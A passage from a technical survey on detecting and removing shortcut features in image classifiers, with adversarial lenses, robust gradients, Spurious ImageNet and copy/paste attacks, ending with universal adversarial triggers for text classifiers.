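To find out what the lens removed, a researcher subtracts each original image from its altered copy, because accuracy shows only that removing something helped. The difference image is usually easier to interpret than an FGSM perturbation. For Rotation, the lens altered the heads and feet of animals and concealed text. For relative patch location, it altered the colour fringes along sharp edges, the shortcut that had surprised earlier researchers. For Jigsaw, it changed colours towards the borders of the image, which suggests that the network had been matching colours across neighbouring patches.

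Averaging the changes over many images reveals shortcuts that always sit in the same place. Over 1,280 random test images, the Rotation lens made large changes near the centre, where the objects are, and in the corners, where logos tend to be. A hospital's token should show up the same way.

Repeating the training with several values of λ ranks the features by importance. When λ is high, changes to the image are penalised heavily, so the lens makes only those that hurt F most. In one photograph of a dog, the lens altered the eyes and nose even at λ = 2560, the highest value shown, but altered the legs only when λ had fallen to 320. The main risk in interpreting a lens is assuming that the features it alters first are spurious. Eyes and noses are core features of a dog, and the lens altered them first because they make it easy to tell which way up the animal is. Nothing in the loss separates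 easy features from spurious ones. Minderer and colleagues accept this, and define a shortcut purely by how easily it solves the pretext task.

Lenses can also expose differences between datasets. The researchers trained one Rotation model and lens on ImageNet and another pair on a million frames from YouTube videos. They then ran both lenses on the same images and ranked the images by how much more one lens changed them than the other. The six images at the ImageNet end all showed dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. The images at the YouTube end mostly had strong horizontal and vertical edges. The researchers suspected that this was due to the black bars video makers add to fit a screen, but they did not test this.

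The YouTube lens also reacted more strongly to overlaid text, which is common in video credits. The evidence is visual and comes from pictures with text that the researchers picked by hand, although they picked the larger of their two sets before looking at what the lens had changed. As a repair, the lens recovered about half of the ImageNet accuracy that the network lost by training on video frames instead of ImageNet.

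### A lens for labelled data

Minderer and colleagues left supervised learning, where people supply the labels, for later work. Müller, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Removal for Improved OOD-Generalization*, took it up. They tried a simple lens similar to the original and found its λ hard to set, because the same number controlled both how many shortcuts the lens could find and how thoroughly it could remove each one. Their alternative, the attention lens, splits the work between two U-Nets. Network A produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which marks where to change the image. Network R produces the replacement content. The altered version of an image I is

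A·R + (1 − A)·I

so a mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. The penalty depends only on the mask:

L_repr = max(ρ, average of A) − ρ

Here ρ is the share of the image that the lens may replace without penalty. Within that area, the lens can change pixels by any amount. The whole system trains on the classifier's loss plus λ·L_repr, with the gradient of the classifier's loss reversed before it reaches the lens.

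The lens can exceed its allowance, but this adds a penalty. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the allowance ρ was 2.5%, or about 26 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and the penalty weight λ was 15. Replacing a further 10% of the image therefore adds 1.5 to the penalty. Reducing a perfect ten-class classifier to guessing raises its loss by about 2.3, so a lens would still increase its objective if replacing the extra area had that effect.

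Müller and colleagues added several shortcuts to training images and tested the resulting classifiers on clean images. For CIFAR-10, they added either a dot whose colour or position revealed the class, or a tint over the whole image. They also took greyscale photographs of geese and pelicans from ImageNet and added either a logo at a random position or a large "stock photo" watermark to all the pelicans. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three runs.

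| Data | Planted shortcut | No lens | Simple lens | Attention lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1 | 70.2 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour of a dot | 28.5 | 54.1 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Position of a dot | 41.9 | 55.4 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tint of the image | 30.1 | 49.6 | 42.0 |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9 | 65.5 | 74.1 |
| Geese and pelicans | Watermark | 52.4 | 61.0 or just under | 61.0 |

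For the watermark, the exact figures are 60.9% with the simple lens and 61.0% with the attention lens.

The attention lens nearly undid the damage from the small dots and logo. It helped less with the watermark, even with ρ raised to 10%, and did worse than the simple lens on the tint. Putting the logo on 98% of the pelicans and 2% of the geese gave similar results to putting it on all the pelicans. On the clean birds, the attention lens caused a small loss that is within the noise, but the simple lens reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by about five points, more than the uncertainty in the two figures. Müller and colleagues' conclusion that a lens does no harm when the data contain no shortcut therefore holds only for the attention lens.

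The altered images show that a lens can disable a shortcut without erasing it. The lens recoloured the dots when their colour gave away the class, and painted over them with an estimate of the background when their position did. It countered the watermark by adding watermarks to pictures that had none. A difference image may therefore point to an object that is absent from the original, so the researcher has to compare the changes in each class to see what the lens is cancelling.

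The same team applied the attention lens to a real set of chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. The images came from many sources, the COVID-19 pictures were much newer than the rest, and many had text in the corners. With ρ at only 0.25%, the mask mostly highlighted text and other markers outside the lungs, much like the tokens Zech and colleagues had found.

No shortcut-free test set existed, so Müller and colleagues judged the result with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that most affect a network's output. The maps centred on the corners without the lens and shifted towards the lungs with it. The researchers concluded that the lens had neutralised the text markers, but heat maps cannot show whether the diagnoses became more accurate. Other shortcuts may also have survived, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of an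 NIH image, far more than a lens with such a small allowance can change. The experiment worked better as a probe, because it pointed to specific marks that a researcher could then test.

### Oscillation and the size of the budget

Training with a lens can oscillate. Once the lens has removed a shortcut, the classifier stops relying on it. Removing the shortcut then no longer benefits the lens but still incurs the penalty, so the lens stops, the shortcut reappears in the altered images, and the classifier learns it again. Müller and colleagues reduced this oscillation by giving the classifier every image twice, once through the lens and once directly. The direct copies keep the classifier relying on the shortcut, so the lens still benefits from removing it.

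That remedy is better suited to finding a shortcut than to stopping a classifier from using it. Steady reliance on the shortcut keeps the difference images informative, but it also means that the finished classifier still uses the shortcut to some extent. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this. They aimed for a classifier that does not use only the shortcut, and they warn that it may fail where the shortcut points to the wrong class. It is also unwise to inspect a lens only at the end of training, because it can oscillate and may be doing nothing at that point.

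The budget is harder to get right. In the dot-position experiment, accuracy on clean images peaked at a ρ of about 2.5%, roughly the share of the picture that the dot covered. With a much larger budget, the lens changed so much of each image that the classifier did badly on unaltered ones. The researchers could find the peak because they had planted the dot and had clean images to test on. A held-out set from the same source is a poor substitute because it contains the same shortcut, and so favours budgets that leave it in place. Someone who only wants to probe a dataset can avoid choosing a single budget by training lenses at several and comparing what they alter.

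### Shortcuts spread over the whole image

Any penalty on the lens's changes makes some shortcuts harder to remove than others. The attention lens is penalised by the area it changes, so tinting a whole image incurs the same penalty as repainting it. Minderer and colleagues had the same difficulty when they penalised squared pixel changes. Their lens could replace the random dropping of colours used in earlier work on patch-based tasks, but not a step that standardised the colours of each patch, probably because shifting the colour of a whole image incurs a large penalty. The supervised work was published as *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023), a title that reflects its restriction to local shortcuts.

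One response is to alter the image in a different representation, as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to fine ripples. A faint ripple that covers every pixel may occupy only a few frequencies. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) alters images in this form with two adversarial modules, one built on normalisation and the other on dropout, which removes some of the frequencies. On PACS, a benchmark that tests whether a classifier carries over between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, removing the normalisation module lowered accuracy by 4.0% and removing the dropout module lowered it by 1.4%. The method suits shortcuts that stand out as particular frequencies, so it may not suit a shortcut such as the beach behind a seabird.

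Another response is to change how the penalty measures the size of an alteration. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) learns a set of image alterations and penalises them by how far they move an image's features in a separate, pretrained network, so a large change in pixels can incur only a small penalty if the object remains recognisable. Minderer and colleagues had avoided such penalties because the pretrained network usually needs human labels, which self-supervised learning is meant to do without. The 2026 paper tests its method on "unlearnable" datasets, which contain deliberately added shortcuts that stop a model from learning anything general. Ordinary training with the learned alterations still left accuracy on clean images near 25%, so the 2026 team had to generate several altered versions of each image and train on whichever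 one the model handled worst, at least early in training.

### Erasing the features that matter

A lens with enough freedom will remove core features too, since that also makes the model fail. Feeding in the original images and adding randomness both limit the damage. *Viewmaker Networks* (2020) trains a perturbing network against a SimCLR-style model, with an ℓ1 limit on the perturbation. The perturbing network also receives random noise, so it alters the same image differently each time.

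In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) examined what such a network does when an image contains two useful features. They laid digits, shapes or letters over CIFAR-10 photographs and later tested whether the model could recognise both the photograph and the overlay. The perturbing network often targeted the overlay, adding strokes to digits until they were unreadable and drawing squares around shapes. The model still learned the overlays, because enough of the altered copies left them intact. With digits, it reached 94.3% on the digit and 69.3% on the photograph, compared with 86.7% and 58.8% for hand-designed alterations. With letters, it did better on the overlay (96.9% against 94.1%) but worse on the photograph (71.9% against 74.8%). Hiding an easy feature some of the time pushes the model to learn other features while still letting it learn the easy one.

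*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) changes what the model learns from the attack without altering the input. An attacker network selects parts of the input that lead the model to a wrong class, and the model is trained to give every class equal probability when it sees only those parts.

The most thorough recent test of a lens-like method had discouraging results. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) built a U-Net adversary with a mask, replacement content and a penalty on size. To protect core features, the classifier could train on an altered image only if CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, recognised the correct class in it. One dataset consisted of cats and dogs with four planted patterns (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which matched the label in 95% of the images. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on images similar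 to the training data, but worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier did worst, was 0.0%. With the adversary, worst-group accuracy was still 0.0%.

The adversary's alterations often passed the CLIP check even when they damaged or removed the animal. In the first round, the adversary replaced 70–99% of each image with stripes and a green texture, leaving no animal. CLIP still gave the correct class a probability of 0.53 to 0.60 for most of these images, just above the threshold of 0.5. Of all the candidate alterations that damaged the animal, 79% passed the check. On a second dataset, of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, 92% passed.

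The method still failed when Alavi replaced CLIP with a better check, which used the true position of the bird. The adversary found almost nothing, and worst-group accuracy on the birds was 68.4%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training, a difference within the noise. Swapping a background changes about three quarters of the pixels, so the size penalty cancelled most of the benefit, but the adversary did not find these swaps even without the penalty. Training on ready-made swaps of backgrounds and watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%, which shows that the shortcuts could be removed.

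This experiment was a harsher test than the earlier ones for two reasons. The adversary was a comparison method in a paper that proposes a rival method, and it started with an already trained classifier. That classifier was so confident that the adversary at first received almost no gradient, and after 200 steps it had changed only 0.4% of predictions. Alavi had to rescale the classifier's outputs before the search could start. A lens that trains alongside the model from the beginning is more likely to avoid this problem, because the model is still uncertain at that stage.

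One variant did find planted shortcuts without damaging the animals. It could change each pixel by at most 0.25 of the brightness range, rather than replacing parts of the image. It found the tint and the grating, which are faint enough to fit within that limit, and training against it greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on the tint. It missed the patch and the border, and worst-group accuracy stayed at zero. The attention lens removed small, conspicuous marks but struggled with a tint, so a researcher who does not know what kind of shortcut to expect has reason to run both.

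## Finding image features that people can name

Pixel-level perturbations of ordinary networks are hard to interpret, and an adversarial lens has to be trained alongside the model. The methods below examine a finished model instead. They attack an adversarially trained network, search for changes inside an image generator, or copy pieces of real photographs, so that a person can name what the result shows. Several of them require an extra network, but none of these networks is used to train the model under examination.

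### Why the gradients of robust models look meaningful

Repeatedly changing a photograph's pixels in the direction that raises an ordinary network's score for some class produces a grainy version of the original. If the network was adversarially trained, the photograph starts to resemble the class instead. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, named this property "perceptually aligned gradients". They also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input, so adversarial training is not the only cause. Strong robustness is not necessary either, since *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports interpretable gradients in networks trained against small perturbations, whose accuracy on unaltered images stayed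 close to that of ordinary networks.

According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, a robust model relies mainly on robust features, so an attack has to alter those features to change the prediction, and the perturbation shows visible traits of the wrong class. In the earlier linear example, the input gradient is the list of weights, so it points almost entirely along the faint texture after ordinary training and along the shape after adversarial training.

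Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, state a more general condition. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, called a manifold. A small change u to an image x has a part that runs along the manifold, towards other plausible images, and a part u_off that leaves it. A model f is off-manifold robust if this ratio is small:

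E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

For very weak random noise, f changes by roughly the product of its gradient and the noise. The numerator is then proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part, and the denominator to the squared length of the whole gradient, so the ratio is the share of the squared gradient that points away from plausible images. If a model hardly reacts to implausible changes, its gradient must consist mostly of plausible ones. In experiments, Srinivas and colleagues found that robust models have this property and that it correlates well with perceptual alignment. They also distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which differ in both alignment and accuracy, so a larger training budget does not necessarily make a model more useful for finding features that people can name.

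A meaningful gradient can still point to a spurious feature. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie on the signal. In photographs of cats and dogs against every kind of background, the background is a distractor, but if most of the dogs are on grass, the grass carries information about the label and is part of the signal. The gradient can then reveal the grass, which makes it useful for probing.

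Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse connection, from gradients to robustness. They trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that the classifiers became more robust. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of inputs that a model accepts as members of a class. Inputs that CLIP accepts as "a photo of a bedroom" can look like pure noise, because the set extends in far more directions than the set a person would accept. In more robust networks, the set has fewer dimensions. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows gradients of adversarially trained face recognition models that trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. Robust models also leak more to attackers who try to reconstruct faces,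 which is the privacy problem the paper studies.

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, turned a robust network into a detector of spurious features. Their instrument was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons, and in robust networks such neurons often respond to patterns that people recognise. For each class, the procedure is:

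1. Collect the training images that the robust network assigns to the class. Multiply each neuron's average output on them by the neuron's weight in the class score, which gives its average contribution to the prediction.
2. Keep the five neurons with the largest contributions.
3. For each neuron, find the five images that activate it most, and draw heatmaps of where in each image it responds.
4. Run a feature attack, which changes the pixels to increase that neuron's output and so exaggerates whatever it detects.
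5. Show all this to five crowd workers, along with a description of the class. They decide whether the pattern belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them choose the main object, the neuron counts as core, and otherwise as spurious.

The feature attack helps when the heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the attack exaggerated the wires. Step 1 also matters, because an earlier method picked out neurons associated with the model's mistakes. That method misses a spurious feature that leads the model to the right answer, as a hospital's token does on X-rays from the hospitals in the training data.

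Singla and Feizi applied the procedure to 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, collecting 5,800 individual judgements on 1,160 neurons. The workers marked 160 neurons as spurious, in 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), they marked all five neurons as spurious.

Each label then has to cover more than five images. Singla and Feizi applied it to the 65 images in the class that activated the neuron most. In a second crowd study, workers compared the strongest and weakest of those images for each spurious neuron, and in 152 of 160 cases most of them saw the same pattern in both. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images with soft masks m that mark core and spurious regions. To test any other classifier, a researcher adds random noise z to one kind of region:

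x′ = x + σ·(z ⊙ m)

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Singla and Feizi chose to add noise to the region rather than black it out because ordinary classifiers have never been trained on images with black patches.

An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise with σ = 0.25 on a spurious region such as the water lowered this by at least 41.5%, while noise on a core region such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature caused a drop at least 20% higher than noise on some core feature did. But averaged over all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two. This result may be partly due to the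 test itself, because noise can disturb a network wherever it falls and the masks only roughly outline each pattern.

The procedure can only find features that the robust network has learned, and there is evidence that robust networks may themselves rely on backgrounds. It is also poorly suited to spurious signals without a visible location, such as a person's gender. Five neurons per class are probably too few, since the workers found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth neurons than among the higher-ranked ones. However, a labelled neuron remains useful because its output can rank all the images in a class, which is the idea behind *Spuriosity Rankings*.

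### Features that trigger a class on their own

People use some context to recognise objects, and it is not always a fault when a classifier does too. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as those that make a classifier predict a class even when its object is absent. For example, a classifier has learned a harmful spurious feature if it labels a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird in the image.

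They replaced single neurons with combinations of neurons. A network with 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes has to use some neurons for several classes, and the top five neurons for one class may all respond to similar images. For hummingbirds, the top five in Singla and Feizi's network did not reveal the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Let ψ(x) be the list of neuron outputs for image x, each multiplied by its weight in the class score, and let ψ̄ be its average over the training images of the class. PCA gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1. The contribution of direction l to the class score is

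α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l)

The contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class score. This works well for features that appear in only some of a class's images. For example, the feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and had its own direction.

To see what a direction represents, Neuhaus and colleagues attacked a robust network, starting from a plain grey image and taking 200 steps to increase α_l within an ℓ2 budget of 30. The starting image has no features, so any that appear come from the network. For the feeder direction, the result shows a feeder without a bird, whereas an ordinary network would have produced noise.

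The attack also reduced the amount of labelling needed. For each class, the researchers generated pictures for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. A direction counted as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the training images consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues give a higher count, 630 features in 357 classes, for a later version of Salient ImageNet that covered every class, but its criteria were weaker.

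They checked these labels on real photographs by sorting the 9 million images in OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l and looking for images that contained the spurious feature but not the object. The robust network and three ordinary ones all classified feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, but the networks still predicted "hummingbird". This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after adding noise, because the images are unaltered and the object cannot have contributed to the prediction.

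Neuhaus and colleagues turned such photographs into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 features. A network's score is an AUC that measures how well its predicted probability for a class separates real test photographs of that class from images with only the spurious feature. A network that ignores the feature should score 1. The test set includes only images that at least two of the four networks used for selection misclassified, so those four score low partly because of how the images were chosen. Comparisons between other networks are fairer.

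They also proposed a correction, SpuFix, which removes the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class score f:

f_SpuFix(x) = f(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious directions of the class

SpuFix requires no retraining and no further labels. To transfer to another network, it finds the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with α_l across the training images of the class, then removes positive contributions along that direction. The table gives some of the results. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes.

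| Network | Training data | Accuracy before and after | Spurious score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0%, 87.0% | 0.910, 0.913 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6%, 88.6% | 0.921, 0.927 |

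SpuFix greatly helped the robust network, which had been used to find the features, but the ordinary networks gained at most 0.025. Pretraining on the larger dataset helped ConvNeXt-L more than SpuFix did, though neither removed the problem.

SpuFix also removes only the positive contributions of a spurious feature. Contributions are measured from the class average, so if photographs with a feeder have positive values, some without one must have negative values, which SpuFix leaves in place. It stops a feeder from triggering "hummingbird", but the network can still lower the score of a hummingbird because the feeder is missing. The method also misses spurious features that influence a prediction without being enough to cause it, and any outside the ten directions a person inspects.

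### Feature-level attacks and copy/paste tests

The attacks in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* work directly on ordinary networks. They alter activations in the inner layers of BigGAN, a network that generates photographs, instead of the pixels of its output. Small changes to these activations tend to produce coherent colours, textures and objects. In the most successful version, BigGAN generates a square patch that covers one sixteenth of the image. The attack searches for a patch that makes the classifier predict a chosen class wherever the patch is pasted, across many photographs and under random distortions.

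A patch meant to make a classifier label everything as a fly would reveal little if it were a picture of a fly, so optional penalties favour patches that look realistic and resemble some other class. Pasting in small photographs of the target class barely worked, giving an average confidence in that class of 0.0024. The generated patches were much stronger, and some still worked when printed. The researchers photographed ten printed patches next to nine everyday objects, and the classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.31, with wide variation.

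Even a patch that people can describe may work for a reason they cannot see. The researchers therefore tested their interpretations with copy/paste attacks, pasting one natural image into another. Patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. Adding a traffic light to one photograph of a bee changed the prediction from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97%. For most attacks they tried up to ten natural patches, and they show the six most successful of 50 images. These examples show that the association exists, but not how often it causes mistakes. The method is also laborious, since someone has to study the patches for each pair of classes, think of an object and try it out.

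*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search with a method called SNAFUE. It generates ten synthetic patches for a pair of classes, then compares the classifier's internal response to them with its response to 265,457 candidate images, nearly all of them natural. It takes the 300 closest matches, leaving out any for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely classes. It pastes these into 50 photographs and keeps the ten matches that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class. People are needed only at the end, to describe what the successful patches have in common.

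SNAFUE found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks that earlier papers had reported on ImageNet. In a larger test, it paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the classifier most often confused with it. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. For example, patches showing cats made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and patches showing young children made it mistake two-seat bicycles for tricycles. In a control test, patches cut from photographs of the target class succeeded 10.4% of the time, so SNAFUE's patches were not unusually powerful. But they are more informative, because the screening had removed images that obviously resembled the target. The method mostly failed for unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one natural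 patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the images.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well such pictures help people find an unknown problem. They planted 12 triggers in a classifier by changing a small fraction of its training images. One trigger made it label any image with a fork as a cicada. They then asked 1,000 people to pick the true trigger from eight options, using pictures from one of nine methods or from all nine together. Feature-level attacks and SNAFUE were the best individual methods, but people using either one were right no more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People did slightly better with all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

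No method helped with triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans. Lenses had similar difficulty with tints. Heatmaps could not replace attacks, because most of the 16 methods tested struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector, even in images that already contained it. Real shortcuts may be harder to find than planted triggers, because planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations and people looking for real shortcuts have no list of eight possible answers to choose from.

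### Patch shortcuts through a proxy model

All the attacks above use gradients or internal activations, but an outside auditor may have only black-box access. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) had only black-box access to the model, plus its training data. They trained a proxy network on that data, then tested their findings from the proxy on the black-box model.

The proxy was a BagNet, which scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. It cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the image, so its patch scores show which places contributed to a prediction. The task was to tell whether a street scene from a driving dataset contained a car. The dataset has segmentation masks, which record which object each pixel belongs to. A patch shortcut is a patch of 17 by 17 pixels whose score for "car" is in the top 1% although the mask shows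 no car there. Many of these patches contained plants, buildings or obstacles, and two examples showed bins and a kerb.

To test whether the black-box model had the same weakness, the researchers copied each patch to all 198 grid positions in its own image. They did not optimise the patch itself. The table shows the average number of positions where the copy caused a false "car" prediction.

| Patch copied into the image | BagNet proxy | Black-box model |
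|---|---|---|
| Patch shortcut | 67.4 | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Patch shortcut, blended into one colour | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| Patch shortcut with its pixels shuffled | 12.2 | 5.3 |

Destroying a patch's content removed most of its effect, so the sharp edges of the pasted square cannot explain the result. But on the black-box model, random patches were more than half as effective as the patch shortcuts. Much of the effect therefore comes from pasting almost any intact piece of scenery in a new position, especially low in the image, where cars usually appear. Weaker transfer is expected because the two networks share only their task and training data.

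The method requires no human labelling once the masks exist, but drawing masks for a new dataset is a lot of work. Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest grouping the important patches and asking a person to name the groups instead. An audit can also miss shortcuts that the black-box model learned but the proxy did not. For example, a BagNet with small patches cannot represent a shortcut that depends on the layout of the whole scene.

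### Auditing several shortcut patterns at once

A model may learn to use different regions in different images, and averaging over the dataset can hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with heatmaps instead of attacks. It builds on OSCAR, a December 2025 method that produces one map of shortcut use for an entire dataset.

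The method compares the model under audit with two other networks. The first, the reference, was trained on the same task using data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, was roughly balanced across the labels. The second was trained to predict the attribute. For each image, the method divides each network's heatmap into a grid and ranks the cells. It then removes whatever the reference ranking can explain from the rankings of the audited model and the attribute network. If the remainders are correlated, the audited model is emphasising regions associated with the attribute that the reference does not rely on. The grid cells that contribute most to the correlation form a shortcut map for that image. A similar calculation, with the attribute and reference networks swapped, gives a map of regions relevant to the task.

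OSCAR averages across images before this comparison. Achara and colleagues keep the maps separate and sort them into eight recurring patterns, and a person can inspect each pattern by looking at the images that express it most strongly. In chest X-rays where they had deliberately linked sex to the diagnosis, the shortcut patterns concentrated around the breast shadow and lower regions outside the lungs. In photographs of faces, the model's error rate was 90% on the ten clearest examples of one pattern. Across five datasets and two architectures, the 20% of unseen images ranked riskiest using the patterns contained far more than 20% of the model's errors.

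They also used the maps to weaken shortcut regions and strengthen task regions inside the finished network. For a transformer trained on the X-rays, this cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups from 36.9 to 24.1 points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. The gap barely changed for a ResNet-50 trained on the same data. Suppressing shortcut regions alone was unreliable on tissue slides and skin images, where the signal may lie in staining, colour or resolution across the whole picture.

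The method can separate several patterns, but all of them relate to one attribute the auditor has already named. It requires that attribute's value for every image used to build it, thousands of images for the balanced training set, and two extra networks. Achara and colleagues suggest finding candidate attributes with another method and testing them one at a time. Feature attacks could supply some of those candidates, since they can reveal a pattern, such as a feeder or a stretch of water, before anyone has thought to label it.

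## Probing text classifiers and reward models

Searching for adversarial attacks is harder in text than in images, although text should otherwise suit attack-based probing because it consists of words that people can already name. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, as with a pixel, but a small step along that gradient usually ends at a point that matches no token.

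Text also has no natural norm for measuring the size of a change. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore usually define the threat model by the type of edit, such as misspelling words, swapping them for synonyms or inserting an unrelated sentence. They then need a separate reason to believe that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged.

### Universal triggers

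A universal trigger is a short phrase that pushes a model towards one chosen output when someone attaches it to any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for such phrases in order to study models as well as to attack them. Their search starts with a filler word, attaches it to a batch of inputs, and computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label, averaged over the batch. Replacing a trigger word with embedding e by a word with embedding e′ changes that loss by roughly

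(e′ − e) · ∇L

This estimate takes one dot product per word, so the search can rank the whole vocabulary. It then tests the most promising words on the model, keeps the ones that work best, and repeats. Because the phrase has to work on many inputs, it can't exploit the peculiarities of any single one, and is more likely to reflect a general rule the model has learned.

The clearest results came from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Wallace and colleagues used SNLI, a dataset for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They used the gradients of two models to search for single words to put in front of the hypothesis, and kept a third model out of the search. The table shows accuracy in per cent before the attack and average accuracy with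 the five best words for each label.

| Correct label | First model | Second model | Model kept out of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5, then 0.8 | 89.5, then 0.5 | 90.9, then 0.6 |
| Neutral | 84.6, then 3.8 | 79.7, then 16.0 | 83.0, then 19.0 |
| Contradiction | 86.3, then 78.3 | 84.8, then 66.6 | 85.2, then 65.8 |

To find out why single words did so much damage, Wallace and colleagues compared them with statistics of the dataset. For each word in the hypotheses, they computed its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

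PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

PMI is high when a word appears with a label much more often than it would by chance. The trigger words had very high PMI with the labels they triggered, and the most damaging one, a negative pronoun, had the highest PMI with contradiction. The researchers also skipped the search and took three words with very high PMI for contradiction, and each cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

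These statistics probably come from the way people wrote the dataset. A crowd worker who has to contradict a caption can do so quickly by adding a negation, and a model can learn to associate negation with contradiction instead of learning the logic. A negative word in front of a sentence may also change its meaning and make "contradiction" the correct label. But this can't explain the whole effect, because one of the three high-PMI words was an ordinary household noun with no bearing on the logic, and it was as effective as the other two.

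Triggers rarely changed other predictions to "entailment", so the drops in the last row of the table are much smaller. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models use word overlap between the two sentences as a shortcut for entailment. A fixed phrase can't increase the overlap in every pair, so this kind of attack can't expose that shortcut, even if the model relies on it heavily.

In a test on film reviews, the researchers had to ban words that express sentiment, because the search would otherwise have returned core features such as "amazing". With the ban in place, adding three unrelated words reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

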